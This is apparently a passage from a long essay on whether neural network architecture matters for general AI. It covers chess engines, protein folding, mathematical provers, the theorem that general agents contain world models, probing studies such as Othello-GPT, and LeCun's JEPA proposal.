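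*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) isolates the effect of search by keeping the network the same. A small network was rated 1,658 when it played its top-ranked move without searching and 3,251 when it searched 100,000 times per move. The last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points. These ratings use a different scale from those in DeepMind's tournament, but a gain of nearly 1,600 points is very large on any Elo scale.

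The chess results show that a network can learn much of what search finds, though it had to learn from a program that searched. They don't test Byrnes's guess that imitating search might be a million times less efficient than building it in. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether a larger network would close the remaining gap. So far, a program seems to need explicit search in practice to play the very best chess, but not to beat nearly all people.

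Chess also shows that an untuned comparison can mislead badly. Ruoss and colleagues found that a convolutional network solved 17.3% of a set of puzzles while the transformer solved 83.3%, but they warned that they had not tuned the convolutional network much. Leela's convolutional network, which its developers had refined for years, solved 95.9% of a larger set without search, slightly more than DeepMind's largest transformer. The Leela team found a similar lead on difficult puzzles for its newest networks in *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network from DeepMind?* (2024).

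Leela's developers have since moved to transformers. Monroe and Chalmers explain that a bishop or rook can act across the whole board, while a convolutional window covers only nearby squares. They also gave the attention mechanism a richer description of how two squares relate. In a small network, this improved the prediction of good moves by 1.8 percentage points over the simplest description, slightly more than they would expect from doubling the network's size.

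"Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model" claims that its network, Chessformer, matches DeepMind's transformer with 30 times less computation, but most of that saving does not come from the architecture. DeepMind's program runs its network once for every legal move, about 20 times per position, while Chessformer runs once and picks the move it ranks highest. Each run takes about 13 billion operations in Chessformer and 21 billion in DeepMind's network. Chessformer was also trained on 500 million games that the chess engine Leela had played against itself, so the two networks learned from different data.

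### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and predicting the shape from the chain was an open problem for about fifty years. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved it for single proteins in 2020, using several parts designed for the purpose. It looks up related proteins in other species, because two positions that tend to mutate together are probably in contact. It also keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids and updates each entry using the entries that link the pair to a third amino acid, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C. Another module, designed for three-dimensional geometry, then places the atoms.

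Meta's ESMFold replaced the first of these parts, the search for related proteins, with a language model trained on millions of protein sequences, which has learned many of the same regularities. It kept a pair table with triangle updates. The usual measure of accuracy, the TM-score, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match with the real shape. On a set of newly determined structures, ESMFold averaged 0.83 and AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.88. ESMFold was clearly less accurate on the harder proteins of the 2020 prediction contest, where it averaged 0.68 and AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.85, but it was much faster.

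Apple's *SimpleFold* (2025) also removes the pair table and the triangle updates. It uses only standard transformer blocks, with small adjustments, and learns to move atoms step by step from random positions into a plausible shape. Its largest version has 3 billion parameters and is competitive with the best earlier models on standard tests. It runs on consumer hardware and does well at predicting the range of shapes a flexible protein can take.

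This is good evidence that triangle updates are unnecessary for accurate predictions, but SimpleFold relied heavily on earlier models. Its training data included around nine million structures predicted by those models, and it takes its description of each amino acid from the language model behind ESMFold. AlphaFold 2 started with only about 170,000 experimentally determined structures and added some of its own predictions. A plain transformer trained on the experimental structures alone might have done much worse, as vision transformers did on small image datasets. SimpleFold shows that the specialised parts can be left out now, but it does not show whether they could have been left out in 2020, and that question matters more for a field with little data.

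### Mathematics

Language models used to make so many mistakes in long arguments that serious mathematics seemed to require a separate proof checker. In AlphaGeometry, which DeepMind published in January 2024, a symbolic program derives everything it can from a diagram. If this doesn't produce a proof, a language model adds a point or line to the diagram, and the symbolic program runs again. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads.

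AlphaProof, also from DeepMind, writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a version of Google's Gemini language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean to give AlphaProof enough practice problems, and AlphaProof learned by reinforcement learning from its attempts to prove them. When a new problem is hard, it generates many variants and trains on them before trying again. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days.

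A year later, general language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without Lean, within the 4.5 hours per session that human contestants get. Formal systems also reached gold level that year. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists one of them, Harmonic's Aristotle, which combines a search for Lean proofs with informal reasoning.

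This is one of the fairer comparisons between designs because the problems were the same for everyone. However, the companies did not disclose how much computing they used, and an informal proof needs a human marker, while Lean checks a formal one automatically. The comparison also provides little evidence about the network itself, because every system here relies on a transformer, though the general models had no built-in checker.

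The two approaches have since largely merged. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* reports that AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, which both use Lean, solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a notoriously hard competition for university students. Numina-Lean-Agent is a general coding model connected to Lean and some search tools, so here the checker is part of the harness. A third system, Seed-Prover 1.5, solved 11 after its model was trained to call such tools itself.

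The early 2026 research results it describes came from the same combination. Aristotle and AxiomProver each produced Lean versions of solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Numina-Lean-Agent worked with two human experts to formalise the Brascamp–Lieb theorem, and one mathematician guided another project through a result in mathematical physics in ten days. A general system needs some way to catch its mistakes in long proofs, but an outside program can do much of that checking, so this need is a weak reason to build a symbolic checker into the network.

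### Rivals that never caught up

Some well-funded approaches failed. The cases above could still give the impression that any design works with enough effort, especially since researchers seldom publish new designs that perform worse than their rivals.

Before neural networks, most language models counted words. To predict what follows "the cat sat on the", such a model looks up how often each word followed that phrase in its training text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-word phrases. Almost none of them appear in the training text, so the model must often fall back on shorter ones. Lack of text was not the main problem, since in 2007 Google built a word-count model from about two trillion words, several times as much text as OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. It improved machine translation, but models of this kind never learned to answer questions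 or write a coherent page. A table of counts treats "the cat sat" and "the dog sat" as unrelated entries, so the counts for one do not help predict what follows the other.

Before 2012, image recognition systems applied a simple learning method to features that people had designed, such as counts of edges in each direction. Tolstikhin and colleagues credit AlexNet, a convolutional network, with overtaking this approach. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, AlexNet's five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The runner-up used hand-designed features, which never regained the lead.

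Chess programmers also spent decades writing rules for judging positions, such as how much a knight or a safe king is worth. Stockfish used such rules alongside its neural network until 2024, when its developers removed them in version 16.1. Programmers still design most of its search, and it still wins championships. That fits Sutton's bitter lesson, which favours search over handwritten knowledge.

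In all three failures, people had fixed in advance how the system would describe its input. Convolutional networks, transformers, the Mixer and both chess networks learn their own descriptions over several layers. Smith and colleagues conclude that compute and data matter most for any "sensibly designed" network, by which they mean one that can represent enough and that passes the training signal stably through its layers. The evidence that designs are interchangeable therefore comes from within deep learning and doesn't extend to every method that could be scaled up.

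The table lists the main comparisons, with the failures at the end.

| Field | Supposed essential | Rival without it | Remaining gap | Fairness of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | Convolution | Vision transformer | None with 90 million images or more; clearly behind with 9 million | Good on data and compute, but the opponent was an older design |
| Vision | Attention, at large scale | NFNet | None at similar compute | Fairly good; the scores come from separate papers |
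| Vision | Convolution or attention | MLP-Mixer | 0.6 points behind the vision transformer | Good; same large dataset and less compute for the Mixer |
| Chess | Very fast search with a small network | Leela | About 50 Elo points in the 2025 final | Different hardware, and Stockfish learns from Leela |
| Chess | Explicit search | DeepMind's transformer | 636 Elo points behind a restricted Stockfish | Same tournament, but Stockfish supplied the training data |
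| Protein folding | Search for related proteins | ESMFold | 0.05 in TM-score on new structures, 0.17 on hard ones | Same proteins; ESMFold is much faster |
| Protein folding | Pair table and triangle updates | SimpleFold | Small on standard tests | Weak; it learned from earlier models' predictions |
| Mathematics | Built-in proof checker | General language models | None at the 2025 Olympiad | Same problems, undisclosed compute |
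| Language | Learned features | Word counts | Never closed | Ample text, but a much simpler method |
| Vision | Learned features | Hand-designed features | 10.9 points more errors in 2012, never closed | Same contest and images |
| Chess | Learned evaluation | Handwritten evaluation | Never closed; Stockfish dropped it in 2024 | Good; both ran inside the same engine |

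## Must every general agent contain a world model?

Chess programs don't have to learn what their moves do, because programmers build in the rules. Nobody can write down the rules of the whole world, so a general AI needs another way to predict what its actions will do. The obvious candidate is a world model, although Rodney Brooks thought robots could do without one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model, whatever its design.

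### What the theorem assumes

The theorem concerns an agent acting in an environment with a finite number of states. *P* is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent always sees the current state, that these probabilities never change, that the agent has at least two actions, and that it can get from any state to any other.

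A goal consists of up to *n* sub-goals in a fixed order. Each sub-goal is a state or an action that must occur now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also include alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The better choice depends on how likely each plan is to work, so the robot's choice gives information about those probabilities.

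For every goal with up to *n* sub-goals, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1−*δ*) times the best possible chance. If *δ* is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this one must succeed at least 72% of the time. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an estimate of every *P* with a limited error. Someone who has these one-step predictions can chain them to simulate any plan.

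### How an agent's choices reveal probabilities

Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with some probability *P*, and that the door closes again afterwards. An observer who doesn't know *P* can find it by giving the agent a goal with two alternatives:

- Raise the left arm, then press the button ten times and have the door open at most *k* times.
- Raise the right arm, then press the button ten times and have the door open more than *k* times.

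The agent can't influence the door, so all it can do is choose the likelier alternative, and the arm it raises reveals its choice. If *P* is 0.7, the chances are as follows:

| *k* | At most *k* openings (left arm) | More than *k* openings (right arm) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% |
| 6 | 35% | 65% |
| 7 | 62% | 38% |
| 8 | 85% | 15% |

The best possible agent raises its right arm when *k* is 6 and its left arm when *k* is 7. The observer sees the switch at 7 out of 10 and estimates that *P* is about 0.7. An agent with a *δ* of 0.1 must also switch at 7, because the worse alternative is never close enough to the better one. An agent with a *δ* of 0.5 may settle for half the best chance, so it could switch at 6, 7 or 8. The observer can narrow this range by asking for more presses, and can recover the whole world model by repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and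 next state.

A goal with *N* presses has 2*N* + 1 sub-goals, one for the arm and two for each press. Richens and colleagues proved that the error of the estimate is at most

√(2*P*(1−*P*) / ((*n*−1)(1−*δ*)))

With *P* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, the limit is √(0.5/45) ≈ 0.105 for *n* = 51 (25 presses) and √(0.5/450) ≈ 0.033 for *n* = 501 (250 presses). Even a poor agent must contain an accurate model if its goals are long enough. For example, an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate reaches the same limit of 0.033 at *n* = 4,501.

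The theorem is much weaker for rare events. If *P* is 0.01, the limit at *n* = 51 is 0.021, about twice the probability. An agent could therefore meet the standard without learning that a one-in-a-hundred accident can happen.

Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes don't need a world model of this kind. If one button opens the door more often than another, such an agent should press the first button, whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 2% and 1%. Richens and colleagues proved that the agent's choices put no limit on the value of *P*, even if the agent is perfect.

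They also tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. With goals of a fixed length, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents that had learned from 500 random steps to 0.034 for agents that had learned from 10,000. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's standard, but the procedure still worked well on average. That is encouraging, because no real agent has a guarantee that covers every goal. However, these agents learned an explicit model and planned with it, so the experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from behaviour, but not that a model-free agent forms one.

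### Agents that act at random or see only part of the world

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions. The original proof covers only agents that always make the same choice in the same situation. An agent that tosses a coin to decide which arm to raise gets at least half the best possible chance of success and reveals nothing about the door. Cifuentes therefore required *δ* to be below one half. Under that condition, agents that choose randomly also contain a world model, though the guarantee is weaker. For *P* = 0.5, *δ* = 0.1 and *n* = 501, the limit on the error is about 0.046 instead of 0.033.

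Cifuentes also proved the result for agents that can't fully see the state they are in. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals have no deadline. An agent that moves at random will eventually press the button ten times, so it needs knowledge only to decide which arm to raise. It may achieve the goal without being able to tell that it has.

Cifuentes acknowledges that the result depends on how the goals are set. If the goals refer to what the agent observes rather than to the true state of the world, a perfect agent may not need to know the probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false. These limits are serious in practice because people usually want a job done soon and want the agent to be able to tell when it has finished.

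The theorem's original goals are strange because a goal about 250 presses covers every possible order of successes and failures. Cifuentes made the theorem harder to avoid by showing that much simpler choices are enough, such as a choice between making the door open five times in a row and having it stay shut three times in a row.

### What the theorem implies for design

The proof uses only the agent's choices, so it applies equally to a transformer, a recurrent network and a robot with a hand-drawn map. It supports the claim that a general agent must somehow have the information that a world model contains, but not the claim that designers must build in a separate module to hold that information.

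Richens and colleagues also argue that if agents have to learn a model anyway, model-free designs lose one of their main attractions, which favours designs that tackle the modelling problem directly. That may be good engineering advice, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem as proof that general-purpose agents need world models, and argues that language agents still lack a general-purpose one. The theorem can't show that they lack one, because it implies that any agent that was general enough would already contain a model. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, explains that one network can learn both to predict and to act, without separate models. The model might also be a program outside the network that the agent writes for itself, as GPT-6 Astra has done for puzzle games.

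It is also debatable whether information that an observer can recover from behaviour counts as a model. A huge table could list which arm to raise for every goal. An observer could work out the door's probability from the table, although the table never predicts anything. Richens and colleagues concede that they have proved only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. In any realistic environment such a table would be impossibly large, so a real agent probably needs a compact way to work out its answers. A model that it uses to do so is the natural candidate, but the theorem doesn't establish that the agent uses one.

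Real agents also don't fit the assumptions very well. The proof assumes the agent can return to the same state repeatedly, but a surgeon can't undo an operation and try it 250 times, and real environments change. The theorem also covers only agents that are already competent. A general AI in a new job might do badly until it learned how things worked there, so being able to build a model would matter more than starting with one.

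A person could also fall short of the theorem's standard and still be generally intelligent. An excellent cook, for example, might choose badly between a bet that at most 12 of 25 soufflés will rise and a bet that more than 12 will. The theorem makes it likely that a general AI will contain something like a world model, but it doesn't prove that the systems people build will contain one. Researchers have to look inside trained networks to find out whether they do.

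### A board inside a network that saw only moves

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known case, Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained to continue games of Othello. In this game, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. The network received only lists of moves, with one token for each square, and no description of the rules or the board.

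After the model was trained on 20 million random games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It had not simply memorised games, because Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible, which removed a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

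The researchers then trained a probe, a small separate network that predicts the contents of each board square from Othello-GPT's internal activity. At the best layer, its error rate was 1.7%. With an untrained copy of Othello-GPT, the error rate was about 26%, so the probe's accuracy depended partly on what Othello-GPT had learned in training.

The most important test was whether the network used this board. Li and colleagues changed the internal activity so that the probe would report a disc of the other colour on one square, then checked whether the predicted moves changed to match. Measured against the legal moves on the altered board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors per position before the change and 0.12 after it. The method worked even for positions that could never occur in a real game. The board therefore affects what the network does, which answers the worry about the table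 of arms, at least for this network.

Other networks gave similar results. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven language models trained on Othello, including GPT-2, T5 and Llama 2, all learned the board's layout and represented it in similar ways. All seven are transformers, though, so this is not evidence about other architectures. In Sudoku, transformers seem to represent groups of squares as well as single ones. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes attention heads that each focus on particular rows, columns or boxes and suppress the digits already there.

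Richens and colleagues would not count a representation of the current board as a world model, since they require predictions of each action's results. But the difference is small in Othello, because the network can't keep its representation accurate without working out which discs each move flips.

### A map of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argued that making legal moves is weak evidence that a system has a coherent world model. They imagined a Connect Four board with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random would make a legal move more than 99% of the time, because the columns are rarely full.

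Researchers trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each set of directions gave the start, the destination and the compass direction of every turn. One transformer learned from the shortest routes and another from routes that wandered at random. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and 97% of the first transformer's routes were the shortest possible.

Vafa and colleagues then used a stricter test, which checked whether a network allowed the same continuations for any two routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination. A true map would score 1. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, and the one trained on random wandering scored 0.50. Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the second network's routes, which included streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

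The network trained on shortest routes produced valid routes 99% of the time without detours. Replacing 1% of its turns with random legal ones lowered that to 69%, and replacing 10% lowered it to 8%. The network trained on random wandering still produced valid routes 74% of the time with three quarters of its turns replaced.

These results suggested that the networks had learned a patchwork of shortcuts. But Vafa and colleagues judged the networks only by their output, and even a network with a perfect map can make errors if it mistakes its position on that map. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examined the internals of the network trained on random wandering and found that roughly this had happened.

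The internal map was accurate enough that, for 99.6% of intersections, Beckmann and colleagues could identify the taxi's location from the network's activity at least 90% of the time. They also edited the activity so that it represented the taxi at a different intersection next to its destination. In 93% of 200 test cases, the network then chose the turn that led to the destination from the new location, which it never did without the edit. A separate part of the activity indicated the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the network still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant places.

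The problem was that the network represents more than 4,500 intersections in a small space, so their representations overlap. On long and unusual trips, the signal for the true location weakens, and the signal for a wrong intersection can replace it. The test trips were much longer than the training trips, with a typical distance to the destination of 32 moves instead of 9. Many of these errors are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations.

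When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct location, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. On trips with frequent detours, the success rate rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%. So the network had a faithful map but could not use it reliably. A general agent would need both the map and the ability to use it reliably.

The network trained on shortest routes did have a poor map, even though it found those routes well. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections from its activity. A narrow task evidently doesn't force a network to learn a proper map. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello. The network trained on random games passed their tests, but a copy trained on championship games, where players avoid bad moves, failed as soon as they forced it to make unusual moves.

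This pattern fits the theorem, which applies only to agents that can reach many different goals. But the amount of data also differed. There were about 30 times as many random taxi routes as shortest ones, and over a hundred times as many random Othello games as championship games. Quantity is probably not the whole explanation, because a third taxi network learned from 31 million slightly varied shortest routes and its map was almost as bad.

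Architecture and training goal also affected how well the networks performed. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that transformers with more layers did substantially better on the taxi task, while wider ones hardly improved. Beckmann and colleagues compared two such deep networks, neither of which had a separate part for the map. They recovered 81.9% of the street connections from the network with ordinary training and 94.8% from the one that had also learned to predict its own next internal state.

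### Ellipses or forces

A network can also learn a coherent model that isn't the one researchers hoped for. In 2025 Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the orbits of planets. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) reports that its predictions were very accurate, but nothing inside it corresponded to the force of gravity.

Liu and colleagues found two reasons, the first of which was the format of the data. The original researchers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, so the network started training with no information about which bins were neighbours. It never fully learned this, even from 20 billion tokens, and calculating gravity requires accurate distances. Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks the coordinates as plain numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

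The second reason was how much of the past the network could use. With the previous 100 positions available, the network represented the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly, much as Kepler described orbits, but represented the force less well. With only the last two positions, it represented the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well. Under Newton's laws, two recent positions are enough to predict the next one, so with the short window the network almost had to calculate the force.

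Liu and colleagues conclude that designers must constrain an architecture to make it favor simple, local mechanisms. Their experiment shows that a design choice can determine which model a network learns, but that choice was only to shorten the window, not to build in any physics. The network with the long window also predicted more accurately. Knowing the force would matter more if a rocket pushed the planet off its ellipse, but the training data contained no such pushes and the network had no actions to choose. An agent that had to steer a spacecraft toward many destinations would have much more reason to learn about forces.

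## Must the world model be built in as a separate part?

The theorem of Richens and colleagues implies that a sufficiently general agent encodes a model of its world, but the model could be anywhere in the system. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, thinks designers should build the model as a separate module and train it in a particular way. He described this design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. In late 2025 he left to found AMI Labs, short for Advanced Machine Intelligence, in Paris. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that the company raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round and was valued at $3.5 billion. In a statement carried by EDB, Singapore's economic development board, AMI promises systems that predict the consequences of actions and use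 those predictions to plan.

### Six modules

LeCun's proposed agent has six parts:

- **Perception** estimates the current state of the world from the sensors.
- **The world model** fills in what the sensors miss and predicts what would follow from a sequence of actions.
- **The cost module** gives each state a number for how bad it is. Designers fix one half of it, which plays the role of pain or hunger. The other half, the critic, learns to predict future costs.
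- **The actor** proposes sequences of actions.
- **Short-term memory** stores past, present and predicted states with their costs.
- **The configurator** sets up the other modules for the task at hand.

Suppose the agent is driving toward an icy bend. The actor proposes keeping its speed, the world model predicts a skid, and the cost module gives the skid a high number. Every module is differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a small change in its actions would change that number and improve the plan before it acts. It then carries out only the first action, looks again and makes a new plan. Engineers have used this method, called model-predictive control, since the 1950s, usually with equations they wrote themselves, whereas LeCun wants the model to be learned.

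For long tasks, LeCun proposes a stack of world models. His lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI* (2024) give the example of someone in a New York office who wants to be in Paris. The top level plans to reach the airport and catch a plane. The level below breaks "reach the airport" into going down to the street and finding a taxi, and lower levels plan in still finer detail.

In LeCun's proposal, designers would build in the modules and the basic drives, but the knowledge in the world model would come from training, so the proposal doesn't obviously break Sutton's rule against building in what people have discovered. It is also unfinished. LeCun calls the configurator the most mysterious part because the paper doesn't specify how that module would find the right subgoals, and he describes hierarchical planning as largely unsolved.

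### Predicting a summary instead of the pixels

A driver has to anticipate what nearby cars will do but can ignore the leaves on the roadside trees, as Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) puts it. A network trained to predict every pixel of the next video frame can't ignore the leaves, because they count toward its error. LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns the present, *x*, into a list of numbers *s*(*x*) that summarises it, and an encoder also turns the future, *y*, into a summary *s*(*y*). A predictor then estimates *s*(*y*) from *s*(*x*) and the planned action *a*:

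error = distance between predictor(*s*(*x*), *a*, *z*) and *s*(*y*)

The extra input *z* stands for whatever the present doesn't determine, such as whether the car ahead will turn left or right. Different values of *z* give different plausible futures. The encoder can also leave unpredictable details out of the summary.

That freedom creates a problem called collapse. If the encoder gives every scene the same summary, the predictor can always predict that summary, so the error is zero even though the network has learned nothing. *Critiques of World Models* (Xing, Deng and colleagues, 2025) proves that this solution minimises the error.

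JEPA's designers therefore add other terms to the training goal. One method, VICReg, penalises the network if any number in the summary varies too little from scene to scene, which rules out a constant summary. The network could still satisfy this term by repeating one useful number throughout the summary, so a second penalty applies when two of the numbers rise and fall together. A further term limits how much information *z* carries, since otherwise *z* could contain the answer.

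Another family of methods takes the target summary from a slowly updated copy of the encoder. V-JEPA 2, Meta's main video model of this kind, works this way. In his slides, LeCun lists it as a disadvantage that nobody completely understands why these methods work. Xing and colleagues object that all these safeguards are hard to tune. But their proof covers only the error without any safeguard, so it shows that JEPA needs a safeguard but not that JEPA fails with one.

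### Do errors grow with every token?

LeCun told a Harvard audience in 2024 that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", meaning language models that write one token after another. He argued that if each token has a probability *e* of making the answer wrong, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1−*e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, the probability that a thousand-token answer is correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004. He considered this unfixable without a major redesign, and PPC Land reports that he repeated the argument in September 2025.

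The arithmetic is right. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists what it assumes: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent of each other, and no error can ever be repaired. LeCun has himself called independence a strong assumption, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

Errors are probably spread very unevenly. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that a small share of key tokens carries most of the risk. If 50 of the thousand tokens are key and have an error rate of 1%, while the other 950 have a rate of 0.001%, the chance of a flawless answer rises from 0.004% to about 60%.

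The ability to correct mistakes matters even more. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and, once wrong, a 10% chance at each step of correcting itself. In the long run it is on the right track 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01) ≈ 91% of the time, whether it writes a thousand tokens or a million. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a decline in reliability with length, but only by assuming that later tokens never bring an answer closer to the correct one. That assumption suits a password better than a proof, because in a proof a model can write "this step fails" and try something else.

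Miranda proposes measuring which of these pictures fits real systems but reports no results yet. The general language models that won gold at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad already give a rough idea. A model that gets half of its 10,000-token answers right can have an unrepaired error rate of at most about 0.007% per token. Training can reduce this limit on reliability, so it is a weak basis for an impossibility claim.

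Errors can build up in the same way in JEPA, because an agent planning ten steps ahead feeds each of the world model's predictions back in to get the next. Xing and colleagues conclude that JEPA is itself autoregressive in effect. LeCun's agent deals with this by carrying out one action, looking at the result and planning again. A language model does much the same when it runs its code and reads the error message.

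*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) describes a better version of the worry. During training, a language model always sees the correct earlier tokens, so it can learn to continue an answer from those clues without learning to plan the beginning. Both a transformer and Mamba failed in this way on a simple puzzle about finding a path through a graph. Training the same network to predict several tokens ahead without seeing the earlier ones helped in some cases. Since this changed only the training goal, the puzzle provides evidence against one way of training but little evidence about architecture.

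LeCun's 2024 slides also listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and tool use among the things language models were not good for. A year later, general language models reached Olympiad gold without a separate world model. By July 2026, LeCun had shifted his emphasis. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he now accepts that these models handle sequences of symbols well and pass exams, but says they will not reach real intelligence because they do not understand the physical world.

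### Is video too complicated to generate?

The argument about the physical world begins with the fact that a language model can give a probability to each of the 50,000 or so words that might come next, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. Dawid and LeCun (2023) explain in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* that a network that has to make a single prediction in this situation predicts the average of all the possibilities. If a ball might roll left or right, the network draws a faint ball in both places.

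Dawid and LeCun add that listing the probability of every possible sequence of the next hundred words is just as hopeless. Language models can write hundred-word passages without that list because they choose one word at a time. Image and video generators also avoid the problem. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little at a time until it reaches one sharp picture, so it doesn't have to average the possible pictures.

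LeCun's statement on a 2024 slide that "Generative Architectures DO NOT Work for Images" now looks wrong if it is read as a claim about producing images. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces a transformer that combines diffusion with step-by-step generation. The model takes in text, images, video and 3D scenes, and can output a minute of video while a user steers the camera. World Labs reports that it keeps improving with more training compute.

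A model that doesn't draw every pixel can have a practical speed advantage in planning robot movements, which supports a narrower version of LeCun's claim. A convincing video can also be wrong about what happens when a gripper closes on a cup. When Meta's researchers planned robot movements with a version of Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia, each action took about four minutes. V-JEPA 2 succeeded more often at handling objects and took about 16 seconds per action, which is still far too slow for a robot cook.

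### A generative world model

Xing and colleagues agree with LeCun that a general agent needs an explicit world model, but they disagree with nearly all of his design choices for it.

| Question | LeCun | Xing and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What should it learn from? | Mainly sensory data such as video | Every kind of data, including text |
| How should it represent the world? | Continuous numbers | Continuous numbers and discrete tokens |
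| What should training compare? | Predicted and actual summaries | Predicted and actual observations |
| How should the agent use it? | Plan before each action | Practise in simulation by reinforcement learning |

Their case for tokens includes a theorem that a code of discrete symbols can distinguish any two inputs that differ by more than a chosen amount. Using longer strings of symbols keeps the vocabulary small. Recording 100 measurements at 256 levels each would take a vocabulary of 256¹⁰⁰ with a single symbol, but only 256 with a string of 100 symbols. So tokens can capture continuous data, though the theorem doesn't show that a network will learn well from them.

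Xing and colleagues' own design, PAN (Physical, Agentic and Nested), has a diffusion model at the bottom level to handle fine sensory detail. Above it, a transformer predicts tokens that stand for parts of the scene, and at the top a language model reasons about distant consequences in words. A decoder turns predictions back into observations, so training can compare them with what happened. Giving every input the same summary would then produce very poor predictions, so training no longer favors this kind of collapse. However, the network must again represent details such as leaves. Xing and colleagues answer that the bottom level can absorb these details so the higher levels do not have to.

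These critics are promoting a rival product, so they have a stake in the dispute. Still, the people most convinced that general AI needs an explicit world model disagree about whether it should be generative, so the case for JEPA in particular needs results to support it.

### The teenager and the toddler

LeCun's favourite example is the teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving systems need enormous numbers of examples and still fall short. He suggests this is because the teenager already has a world model and knows without trying it that a car taken too fast into a bend will leave the road.

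Self-driving cars have improved since LeCun wrote that. By September 2025 Waymo's taxis had covered about 127 million miles without a driver, and the service has spread to more cities in 2026. The taxis operate only in selected areas, so LeCun can still fairly say that no car can drive everywhere a person can. Waymo's software predicts what other road users will do, and the company has tested it over billions of simulated miles, so its success isn't evidence against world models. But it shows that driving well in a large city doesn't require JEPA. LeCun is still right about the amount of practice, since no company has taught a car to drive in anything like 20 hours.

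But the teenager's 20 hours come after 17 years of watching and moving around. LeCun makes this point himself in *Objective-Driven AI*, where he estimates that a child is awake for 16,000 hours in its first four years and that the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes per second. That comes to 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes, or about 50 times the text used to train a large language model of the time.

Raw bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn, because one moment of vision looks much like the next. People born blind also grow up with general intelligence. Even if the estimate is right, it supports training on video, which companies can do with a transformer, so it doesn't by itself favour a separate module.

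V-JEPA 2 gives a rough test of whether the proposed design learns as efficiently as a child. *World Models* (2026), a survey, reports that it was trained on more than a million hours of internet video. A four-year-old can reliably pick up a box after being awake for less than a sixtieth of that time, though the child also gets to touch things.

### What each design can do with a robot arm

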